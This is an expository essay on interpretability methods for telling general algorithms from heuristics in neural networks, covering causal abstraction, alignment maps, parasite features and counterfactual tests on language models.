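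The obvious reference algorithm for this stage is to update the board after every move, as a person would. OthelloGPT can't make these updates one after another, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report added that the model can't feed its finished board for one move back into the early layers for the next, and doubted that a transformer of this size could run anything much more like an ordinary algorithm. If the commenter is right, OthelloGPT's failure to match the human procedure mostly reflects the limits of its architecture.

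### A heuristic with a formula

A network can also match a known formula very closely and still be using a heuristic. An example comes from elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The *rank* of a curve measures how many solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, essentially all of which come from one starting solution. According to *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums* (Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak, 2024), no algorithm finds the rank of every curve, so mathematicians use heuristics to pick out promising ones.

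One such heuristic counts solutions modulo each prime number p. The count, including one extra point "at infinity", is usually close to p + 1, and a_p is the amount by which it falls short. The *Mestre–Nagao sum* combines these shortfalls for primes below some limit L:

S(L) = (1 / log L) · Σ a_p · (log p) / p

As L grows, the sum should approach 0.5 for a curve of rank 0 and −0.5 for one of rank 1. This requires that the sum converges and that a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for the curve (Kazalicki and Vlah, 2022, *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks*). Even then, the sum may still give the wrong answer at any particular L. Bujanović and colleagues used it to separate curves of rank 0 and 1 within a narrow range of a measure called the conductor. They classified 98.73% correctly with primes up to 3,200, but 97.85% with primes up to 50,000.

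Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to tell rank 0 from rank 1. The input was a rescaled list of 128 numbers. The 31 at prime positions are the shortfalls a_p, which determine all the others. The networks classified about 99% of unseen curves correctly. In the network chosen for closer study, 20 of the 512 neurons in the second layer contained enough information to separate the two ranks almost perfectly. Most of these neurons were more active for rank 0, and the network represented rank 1 mainly by their inactivity.

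Konda then estimated how much weight each of the main neurons gave to each prime. For three of the five most informative neurons, the weights closely matched those in the Mestre–Nagao sum. The best match had a correlation of 0.952 and a rank correlation of 0.997. Almost any weighting that shrinks steadily as the primes grow would have nearly as high a rank correlation. Weighting each prime by 1/p, for example, gives a rank correlation above 0.999 with the Mestre–Nagao weights. The ordinary correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't single out this formula either.

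The network also separated the ranks better than the plain sum in Konda's comparison, so it has presumably learned something more than the sum. The form of this evidence is much the same as in Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, where the network's weights also matched a written formula. But they could prove that their formula gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, whereas mathematicians know that the Mestre–Nagao sum sometimes misclassifies curves. We can therefore use a close match with a known procedure to identify which procedure a network resembles, but we need a separate argument to decide whether that procedure is a general algorithm.

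The elliptic curve example also shows that a researcher can sometimes call a method a heuristic without a reference algorithm. Konda took the correct ranks from a database, and correct answers from any reliable source are enough to show that a method makes mistakes.

### What language doesn't provide

In open-ended language, researchers usually have neither a known algorithm nor a set of right answers. "On Sunday we went to the" can continue with "beach", "cinema" or "hospital", and a researcher can't call any of them wrong. Othello also allows several moves at most points in a game, but its rules define exactly which moves are legal, while no rule defines exactly which continuations are acceptable.

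Even an exact rule can be a weak standard if it accepts most outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. They therefore recommend testing whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same position, and whether it distinguishes different positions over longer continuations. Both tests require a definition of the position, and there is no equivalent definition for a half-finished conversation.

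Some parts of language have right answers. "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are" rather than "is", and a researcher can run a database query written by a model to see whether it returns the right records. Researchers prefer to study such cases. Barman and colleagues chose addition and the word "every" for their tests partly because both have clear reference procedures. Results from these cases may not carry over to the rest of what a language model does.

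It is also hard to name the intermediate quantities a model should compute in open-ended language. As Darade and Thorat note, the relations that matter in language are rarely specified precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm. For "The keys to the cabinet", you could propose that a model finds the subject, checks whether it is plural, and chooses the verb. It is not clear what the corresponding steps would be for advice to a friend who has lost a job. A researcher might train probes for sympathy, urgency or the friend's likely finances, and all of them might succeed. But even in the base-digit task, where the quotient was well defined, its presence at D's position was misleading. A successful probe for a quantity the researcher made up is even weaker evidence, and a probe might fail only because the researcher chose the wrong quantities.

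Open-ended language also has no clear boundary between inputs that belong to the task and inputs that don't. English allows one clause inside another, as in "The rat the cat chased escaped." Adding a third clause gives "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped", which follows the same pattern but which most people can't understand on first reading. If a model handles the first sentence and fails on the second, we could say that it has a heuristic for a task that includes both, or a good method for the sentences people really use. Grammar books don't settle which description is right. A similar problem arises with spelling mistakes, invented words and slang that appeared after the model's training. Without a boundary, a critic can always find an input on which a model fails, but a defender can reply that the input was not part of the task.

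The standard of economy is hard to apply to English because nobody has written down a complete procedure for producing good English, so we don't know how long one would have to be. A model with 100,000 separate rules might be wasteful, or it might be about as compact as English allows. Parts of the language require lists. A short rule turns "walk" into "walked" and "call" into "called", but speakers have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". For irregular verbs, a lookup table is the correct method. When a network learned to add, a large stored list was a sign that it had missed the pattern, but in language the list may hold correct answers that no pattern covers.

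### The true probability of the next word

You could object that language modelling does have an exact standard. Models learn to give a probability to every possible next token, and in the long run the training score is best when those probabilities match the true ones. If "beach" follows "On Sunday we went to the" 8% of the time, a perfect model gives it 8%. On this view, there is one correct set of probabilities even when many continuations are acceptable.

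The main problem is that this standard applies only to outputs and doesn't specify a procedure. An enormous table of the correct probabilities would meet it, and so would any algorithm that computed them. Geiger and colleagues make a similar distinction in the theory of computation. They accept recursive functions as a mathematical description of what can be computed, but not as a model of computation in their sense, because recursive functions don't describe the causal steps. The ideal predictor likewise doesn't specify either the intermediate quantities or how economical a procedure should be.

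Comparing a language model with an ideal predictor of text doesn't agree with the standards we would normally apply. If people who write "47 + 38 =" online put 75 after it in 3% of cases, the ideal predictor gives 75 a probability of 3%. A model that always answered 85 would be better at addition but worse by this standard. We also don't know the true probabilities for ordinary text. Most long passages occur only once, so we can't count what usually follows them, and the answer would depend on whose writing we included.

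A model can also predict well with a method very different from the one a researcher has in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very well. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best fit them made no physical sense and changed with the data. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each orbit was a fixed curve around the sun. Kepler described such orbits geometrically before Newton explained them with forces. The model could likewise have used a general geometric method to continue the curves without computing forces. The experiment is therefore better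 evidence that the model didn't learn Newton's laws than that it used heuristics to predict orbits.

The ideal predictor is more useful when researchers invent the language. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) uses an invented language whose sentences each have three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause with two possible values. The other two stand for effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, the odds after seeing one effect are 4 to 1 that the cause matches it. If the second effect agrees with the first, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If it disagrees, they return to even. Each effect raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

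Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers of about 4,000 parameters each on three separate vocabularies, in which the effects matched the cause with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one vocabulary, the models weren't trained to predict the cause after both effects, so they could handle those cases only by extending what they had learned from the other two vocabularies. The ideal predictor gives the correct odds for the omitted cases, but Mohammadpour and Franke point out that it doesn't predict whether a trained network will reach them.

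Inside the networks, they found that attention roughly averages the evidence from the two effects instead of adding it. The average points towards one value of the cause, towards the other, or towards neither if the effects disagree. But it is about the same whether the network has seen one effect or two that agree. A later step that rescales the activations makes up for this by strengthening the signal when the network has seen two effects. Doubling the average of two numbers gives their sum, so this method can produce the same odds as adding.

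In the omitted cases, the networks favoured the right value but gave it too little probability, because the internal signal grew less than it should have. For example, growth by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 would give odds of 8 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. When the researchers shifted the signal directly, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect changed together, roughly as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires. They regard the mechanism as a genuine implementation of Bayesian inference. That seems fair for the vocabularies with full training, but in the omitted cases the mechanism only approximates Bayesian inference.

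Mohammadpour and Franke could measure how far the networks fell short against the ideal odds, but they had to look inside the networks to discover the averaging and rescaling. Because they had designed the language, they also knew that each sentence had one cause and two effects, and exactly how strongly the effects depended on the cause. Nobody has this kind of information about ordinary text.

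## Can causal abstraction tell a general computation from a heuristic?

When nobody knows a correct algorithm for a task, a researcher can still guess which procedure a network follows and test the guess using *causal abstraction*. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm doesn't have to be correct for the task, so the method is attractive for language, where a linguist's hunch could serve as the candidate.

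### Swapping one step of a procedure

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the relation with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A pair of squares and a pair of stars show the same relation, and so do a square with a circle and a star with a moon. A pair of squares and a star with a moon don't.

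Suppose each input object is a 0 or a 1. An obvious procedure sets B₁ to 1 if the first two inputs match and to 0 if they don't, sets B₂ the same way for the last two, and answers "same" if B₁ equals B₂. This is a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An experimenter can intervene by overriding a rule, for example by holding B₂ at 1 whatever the last two inputs are. An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it would have on another input, which is called activation patching when done on a network.

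Geiger and colleagues also designed a small network by hand that does the task. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair. For inputs x₁ and x₂ they output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are zero if the inputs match, and otherwise their sum is the size of the difference. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences for the two pairs, the network's output is

max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

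Zero means "same" and anything higher means "different". The *alignment map*, which translates the network's values into the procedure's variables, sets B₁ to 1 if the first two neurons have equal values and B₂ to 1 if the last two do.

| | Inputs | First-layer neurons | B₁, B₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| Run 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
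| Run 1 with B₂ from run 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | same |

In the last row, the experimenter has replaced the third and fourth neurons' values with those from run 2. B₁ and B₂ are now both 1, so the procedure predicts "same". The network also outputs "same", although it output "different" in both original runs. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap has the predicted result, which is the case for inputs of 0 and 1.

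Swaps can distinguish procedures that always give the same answers. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, a network could instead compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, and its final answer would always be the same. But if it passed on only the results of those two comparisons, its internal values would be identical in runs 1 and 2, so no swap between the runs could change its answer to "same".

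### Heuristics are causal models too

This rival procedure gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of 0s and 1s, but can fail on shapes. Given two squares, a circle and a star, it finds a difference in both comparisons and answers "same", when the right answer is "different". It is a general algorithm if the task includes only 0s and 1s, and a heuristic if the task includes shapes. We could use swaps to show that a network uses this procedure, but not to decide which task to judge it by.

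Any heuristic can also be a candidate causal model. Adding without carrying has two intermediate variables, the last digit of the units' sum and the sum of the tens digits. A network that added this way would match that model perfectly but not the model for column addition. A bag of heuristics is also a causal model, with one variable for each rule and a final step that adds up the rules' outputs.

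Causal abstraction ranks a researcher's candidate computations by how well they predict the effects of interventions, but it doesn't label the best one as a heuristic or a general algorithm. For "The keys to the cabinet", two candidates might be "agree with the subject" and "agree with the first noun". If the second predicted the effects better, we would call it a heuristic because grammar sometimes requires a different verb form from the one this rule gives. Without a known standard like grammar, we couldn't label the best candidate this way.

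The algorithm that fits the network best may also be only the best of a set of poor candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that earlier studies proposed a few by hand.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Unlike the hand-built network, trained networks often mix several variables in the same neurons. Suppose one neuron holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂. Their values are 1 and 1 in run 1, and 1 and −1 in run 2. Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both variables. To change only B₂, the experimenter can calculate B₁ in run 1 as half the neurons' sum and B₂ as half their difference, replace B₂ with its value from run 2, and convert back, which gives neuron values of 2 and 0.

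*Distributed alignment search* finds such conversions by training. The researcher chooses a candidate algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables. A program rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen dimensions between pairs of runs, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is how often the network gives the predicted output after a swap between runs that the program hasn't trained on.

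Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no group of neurons in a trained network that matched B₁ or B₂, whereas a rotation was enough to find both. But the program trains the map on the algorithm's predictions, so part of the algorithm could end up in the map.

In their example of how this could happen, a second model of the task has a variable D₁ that records whether the first two inputs match and a variable D₂ that holds the final answer. D₂ is calculated directly from all four inputs, and could even come from a lookup table with 16 entries. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. The model has no variable for B₂, but B₂ can be worked out from D₁ and D₂, because it is 1 exactly when they are equal. With that translation, the original procedure matches this model under every intervention. But to change B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed, the experimenter has to change D₂, the final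 answer, along with D₁. So the experimenter's translation, not the model, carries out the last step of the procedure.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

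- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the second condition to show that a layer's activations always identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, put it in one coordinate, and store any other information needed in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map has to convert the coordinates back into activations, and the third condition ensures that it can always produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

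For a large enough network that adds two-digit numbers without mistakes, the theorem covers column addition, a complete table of sums, and a set of rules that together always give the right answer. With unrestricted maps, all three get perfect scores. Causal abstraction could then reject only candidates whose answers differ from the network's, and an ordinary test of the answers would reject those too.

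A perfect map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used small networks that did a version of the same-or-different task with more than 99% accuracy. With rotations, the match to the two-step procedure was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might mean the network no longer used those variables by then. With a more complicated, non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complicated map scored over 80%. One candidate procedure, which copied the first input and did everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their maps weren't powerful enough for that one, since the activations seemed to contain the first input.

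They then tested the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models of every size, which had random weights.

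These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem needs its fifth condition because of runs without a swap. In those runs, the map converts activations and then converts them straight back, which leaves them unchanged, so it can't correct the network's wrong answers. If a network's ordinary answers are wrong, the algorithm isn't a causal abstraction of it by the strict definition, which includes the case of no intervention. The accuracy score, however, comes from runs with a swap, where the map can influence the answer. The theorem shows that the definition is too permissive even when a network does the task. The experiments reveal a separate problem, which is that a network can get a perfect score without doing the task. Researchers can easily avoid the problem with the score by first checking that the network does the task, but the problem with the definition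 is harder to avoid.

Simpler maps were more informative in these experiments. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but said they couldn't turn the intuition into a formal argument. But the linear score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned some of the task by itself.

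### An old argument about rocks

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier, when Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive view of what it means to run a program, almost anything runs any program. Suppose a program goes from state P to state Q and back to P, and a rock in the sun passes through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures P and the second Q, then on this view the rock has run the program.

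David Chalmers answered that a program's state has parts, and that each part must correspond to its own part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails because its labels only describe what happened, so we can't change one part of it and get the result the program would give.

Causal abstraction is a stricter form of Chalmers's answer, so Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument. The theorem's map gives each variable its own place, and the swaps have the predicted results. The theorem is also narrower in that it doesn't imply that a rock can add, only that a network that can add does so by every method at once.

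Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "implements". If the map exists, then for every change to the algorithm it specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect. They think someone who wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs could hardly ask for more. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. We usually see only a small sample of what a network does, and we want to know how it will handle new inputs or respond to further training.

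Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the two-step procedure explains this, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows, as long as they can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. We can't make this prediction from a map that fits only the old inputs. The complicated maps for the Pythia models had this weakness, and failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data.

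This reply is reasonable, but it means that causal abstraction must be combined with a separate test of prediction on new inputs. Allowing only linear maps would be simpler, and Geiger and colleagues see some justification for it, since later layers can easily use linearly stored information. But they also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, using the size of the activations to mark each symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss real variables in such networks.

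### The ideal algorithm with errors, or a messier one without

Most networks make mistakes, so a correct algorithm can match them only approximately. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the same-or-different procedure, except that one pair of different objects puts it in the state it normally enters for matching objects. We could say it runs the ideal procedure but misrepresents this pair, or we could write the exception into the rule for B₂ and say that it runs this messier procedure exactly. Strictly speaking, the messier procedure is the better description under their theory.

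They give two reasons why the ideal might still be the better explanation. It is simpler, and simpler explanations may predict more. The network may also be part of a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, so the network is moving towards the ideal. On many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, but if we always choose the messier procedure as the explanation, nothing the network does counts as a mistake.

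Swaps don't help much with this choice. If the experimenter corrects B₂ for the exceptional pair, the network gives the right answer, as both descriptions predict. Their predictions differ only when nobody intervenes, and the messier description is right in that case because it was written to match what the network does. If accuracy were the only criterion, we would keep adding exceptions until the description covered every error the network makes.

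The hand-built network is perfect for 0s and 1s but not for other numbers. For the inputs 0, 0.001, 0 and 1, both pairs differ, so the right answer is "same". The network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so it answers "different". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. An exact description is "ignore the smaller difference if it is less than 1/199 of the larger, then compare". This is slightly messier than the ideal procedure, but it predicts every error from a single rule, and it shows that the mechanism is a heuristic if the task includes such numbers. If the errors had followed no pattern, an exact description would have had to list them, and "the ideal procedure with occasional errors" would have been much shorter and about as informative.

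The same question arose over Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors, which could come from unreliable rules or from an inadequate set of rules. For open-ended language, the researcher also has to choose the ideal, which in arithmetic is the known algorithm.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). They begin with an imaginary language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but give it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

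Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's value for number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, so n is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman". Suppose a map converts these values into two new coordinates, p = g and q = n − g. For "the man", p is −1 and q is 0. For "the woman", p is 1 and q is −2. If we put the woman's p into the run for "the man" and keep q at 0, converting back gives n = q + p = 1, and the model now prefers "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number only because the map defines q using both n and g.

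Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They proved that a linear map can produce one under certain conditions. One direction in the activations must separate the inputs into two groups by some property, and another must change the output when the experimenter moves the activations along it. The two groups must also be compact enough and far enough apart, relative to the distance the activations have to move to change the output. The two directions can be unrelated. The researchers also proved a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

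They then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, they trained a map to make feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects singular ones. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions. On test sentences, swaps along one of these dimensions strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, much more than rotations alone did. To see how this worked, they moved sentences to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. The inputs separated by gender along one diagonal, and the outputs changed from singular to plural along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the same direction separated the inputs and controlled the output.

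Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so that example is unlikely to mislead anyone. The carry in addition is a more serious case, because many people would expect to find one. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier researchers using rotations had failed to find a carry in it. Sutter and colleagues seemed to succeed with the more flexible map. The model normally completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which needs a carry, with 91. A swap with "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Swaps of this kind worked well, and worked best in layer 20.

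The two dimensions had the same crossed pattern as in the gender example. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another moved the answer up or down by 10. When the researchers removed both dimensions from the model's activations, accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions instead. If the model had needed this "carry" to add, removing it should have caused many errors in the tens digit.

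The removal is strong but not conclusive evidence. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the researchers acknowledge, and the drop was slightly larger than for random dimensions, so these two may contribute slightly. The case is stronger because the same method could also link the direction that detects carries to changes in the answer other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying. These results don't show that Llama 3.1 8B has no carry, since the model might store one in a form that linear maps can't find.

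So if a swap that uses a trained map changes the answer to 41 + 38 from 79 to 89, the cause may be a parasite feature rather than a carry.

### Several perfect explanations

Even without flexible maps, a perfect score can mislead because too many explanations can achieve it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without rotation, in the tiny network that computes XOR. It tested two candidate algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". With these two alone, the search found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

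Starting from the network instead of the algorithm also failed to single out one explanation. The search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons did. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data allow only one value for it. By analogy, these explanations are non-identifiable, because they all pass the same tests and we can't use those tests to determine which is right.

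Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the number of neurons in each inner layer rose from two to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

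Both candidates for XOR are correct on every input, so the network has a correct method whichever it uses. The ambiguity is a serious problem for telling a heuristic from an algorithm only if some of the explanations that fit would fail elsewhere in the task, like the procedure that compared the first input with the third. In open-ended language, where the boundary of the task is unclear, a researcher will often be unable to rule this out.

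### Stricter tests

Checking what a swap does to the network's internal state can make the tests stricter. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (November 2025) pointed out that swaps can create activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The researchers found shifts away from natural activations with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

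The shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. It can be harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for these inputs, because the output may then match the candidate algorithm's for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues therefore trained the map with a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. The penalty, which they present as a first step, reduced the shift in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy.

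The penalty may not catch parasite features. Sutter and colleagues point out that the altered state may be one the model often reaches from other inputs. For example, a swap that makes "the man" take a plural verb could put the model in a state that is natural for plural subjects. To detect such a feature, a researcher needs to check where the inputs and outputs separate, as Sutter and colleagues did, or remove the feature and see whether the model still works.

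Another weakness is that researchers often test the steps of an algorithm one at a time. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) proposed four requirements for a valid explanation. Each step must agree with the matching part of the network, and the chain of steps so far must agree with the network up to the same point. Replacing that part, or the network up to that point, with the explanation's calculation must also leave the output nearly unchanged. The chain needs a separate test because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, the final result could be wrong 10% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues tested the rotation method for modular addition step by step but not as a chain.

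*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) proves a theorem about the maps themselves, for networks in which each variable occupies its own block of coordinates. Any reversible change to the coordinates within a block preserves every explanation built on those blocks, but a change that mixes blocks breaks at least one. The model with the unused variable D₁ shows why mixing is risky. Its translation calculated B₂ from D₁ and D₂ together, so changing one variable of the procedure meant changing two parts of the model. But distributed alignment search also has to mix neurons to find variables spread across them, so banning all mixing would exclude genuine variables too.

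Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest changing what researchers claim as well as how they test. They want each study to state which quantity it measures, which interventions it uses, and which rival explanations its evidence can't separate. For example, if a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing them causes more refusals, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that these activations are the mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

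By this standard, the swaps in Llama 3.1 8B support the claim that changing one direction in layer 20 changes the tens digit of the answer. To claim that the model adds by carrying, a researcher would also have to rule out a parasite feature, but the removal experiment suggests that there is one.

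## Can answers to altered inputs tell them apart?

Swapping internal values only tests a network on the inputs used for the swaps. A more direct way to test a proposed rule is to change the inputs so that the rules the network might be following give different answers, then see which answer the network gives. A network shows *counterfactual generalization* if it still answers correctly on such inputs. Researchers can also use this test on commercial models whose weights are secret.

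### Three rules for one verb

When a language model chooses between "is" and "are", it might match the verb to the first noun in the sentence, the nearest noun before the verb, or the grammatical subject. All three rules give "is" after "The key" and after "The key to the cabinet", so a model could complete such sentences correctly using any of them. The rules give different answers only when the nouns differ in number.

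| Sentence | First noun | Nearest noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets ... | is | are | is |
| Next to the keys, the cabinet ... | are | is | is |

A model that chooses "is" in the first sentence isn't using the nearest noun there, and one that chooses "is" in the second isn't using the first noun. Of these three rules, only the subject rule gives the correct verb in both sentences.

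But a model could also be right both times by skipping every noun introduced by a preposition and making the verb agree with the first remaining noun. This rule fails on "The guards say the key", where it picks "guards" and gives "are". You could then add an exception for verbs like "say", and someone else could find a sentence where the exception fails. No finite set of sentences can rule out every such rule. If ten sentences remain untested, a rule could give either verb in each, so 1,024 sets of answers fit everything observed. Most of these rules are as contrived as quus, but some are plausible. For example, a model might make the verb agree with the subject in short sentences and with the nearest noun in long ones.

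Altered inputs can refute a stated rule, but they can't confirm a rule that survives the test. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes earlier findings that language models do worse when a noun comes between subject and verb, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets is", and take longer in training to reach their best performance on such sentences. This may indicate surface heuristics. But *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model did better than people on almost all of the nested agreement structures in one comparison, so a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun is a poor description of that model.

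### Two kinds of counterfactual

Researchers call both altered inputs and altered activations counterfactual. If you change "cabinets" to "cabinet" and run the model again, you learn what it does with another sentence. In an interchange intervention, you keep the sentence and replace an internal value to learn what that value does. The two tests can give different results. On familiar sentences, a model may respond to the replacement exactly as the subject rule predicts, yet fail on a new kind of sentence because it never computes the right value there.

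The word "counterfactual" also has a narrower use in tests of reasoning. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a model has to work out a hidden value from what a program did, then say what the program would have done under other conditions. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on coding questions that revealed the hidden value, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it. The inference is an extra step, so the gap doesn't show that they used heuristics for the easier questions.

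### From sentence pairs to base 9

An influential early test concerned inference between sentences. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three heuristics:

- The first sentence implies any sentence made from its words.
- It implies any unbroken run of its words.
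- It implies any complete clause or phrase within it.

The first rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In a widely used training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the contradicting examples had a word like "not" in the first sentence only, so a model could answer them correctly using another heuristic.

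McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, half of which made the heuristics fail, and generated 1,000 examples from each. They tested four models, including BERT, a transformer that scored 84% on the ordinary test. All four nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second. On examples where it did not, their accuracy was usually below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%.

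*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to much more general models by altering the rules of 11 tasks, including addition. The altered addition was in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so you carry at nine instead of ten. For 47 + 38, the units add up to fifteen, which is one nine and six, so you write 6 and carry 1. This gives 86 instead of the base-10 answer, 85.

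GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9, even when the prompt encouraged it to work step by step. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which are common in computing, than in base 11 (56.5%). GPT-4 also identified the main subject and verb in 88% of ordinary English sentences, but in 63% to 68% of sentences with rearranged word order.

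Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the usual conditions. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, so they didn't conclude that the models had only memorized answers. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples.

### What newer models do

Models now handle some of these alterations much better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small test of number puzzles in different bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models up to 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved all the base 10 additions. In base 7 multiplication, the models failed to solve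 an average of 40% of the problems. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unfamiliar base.

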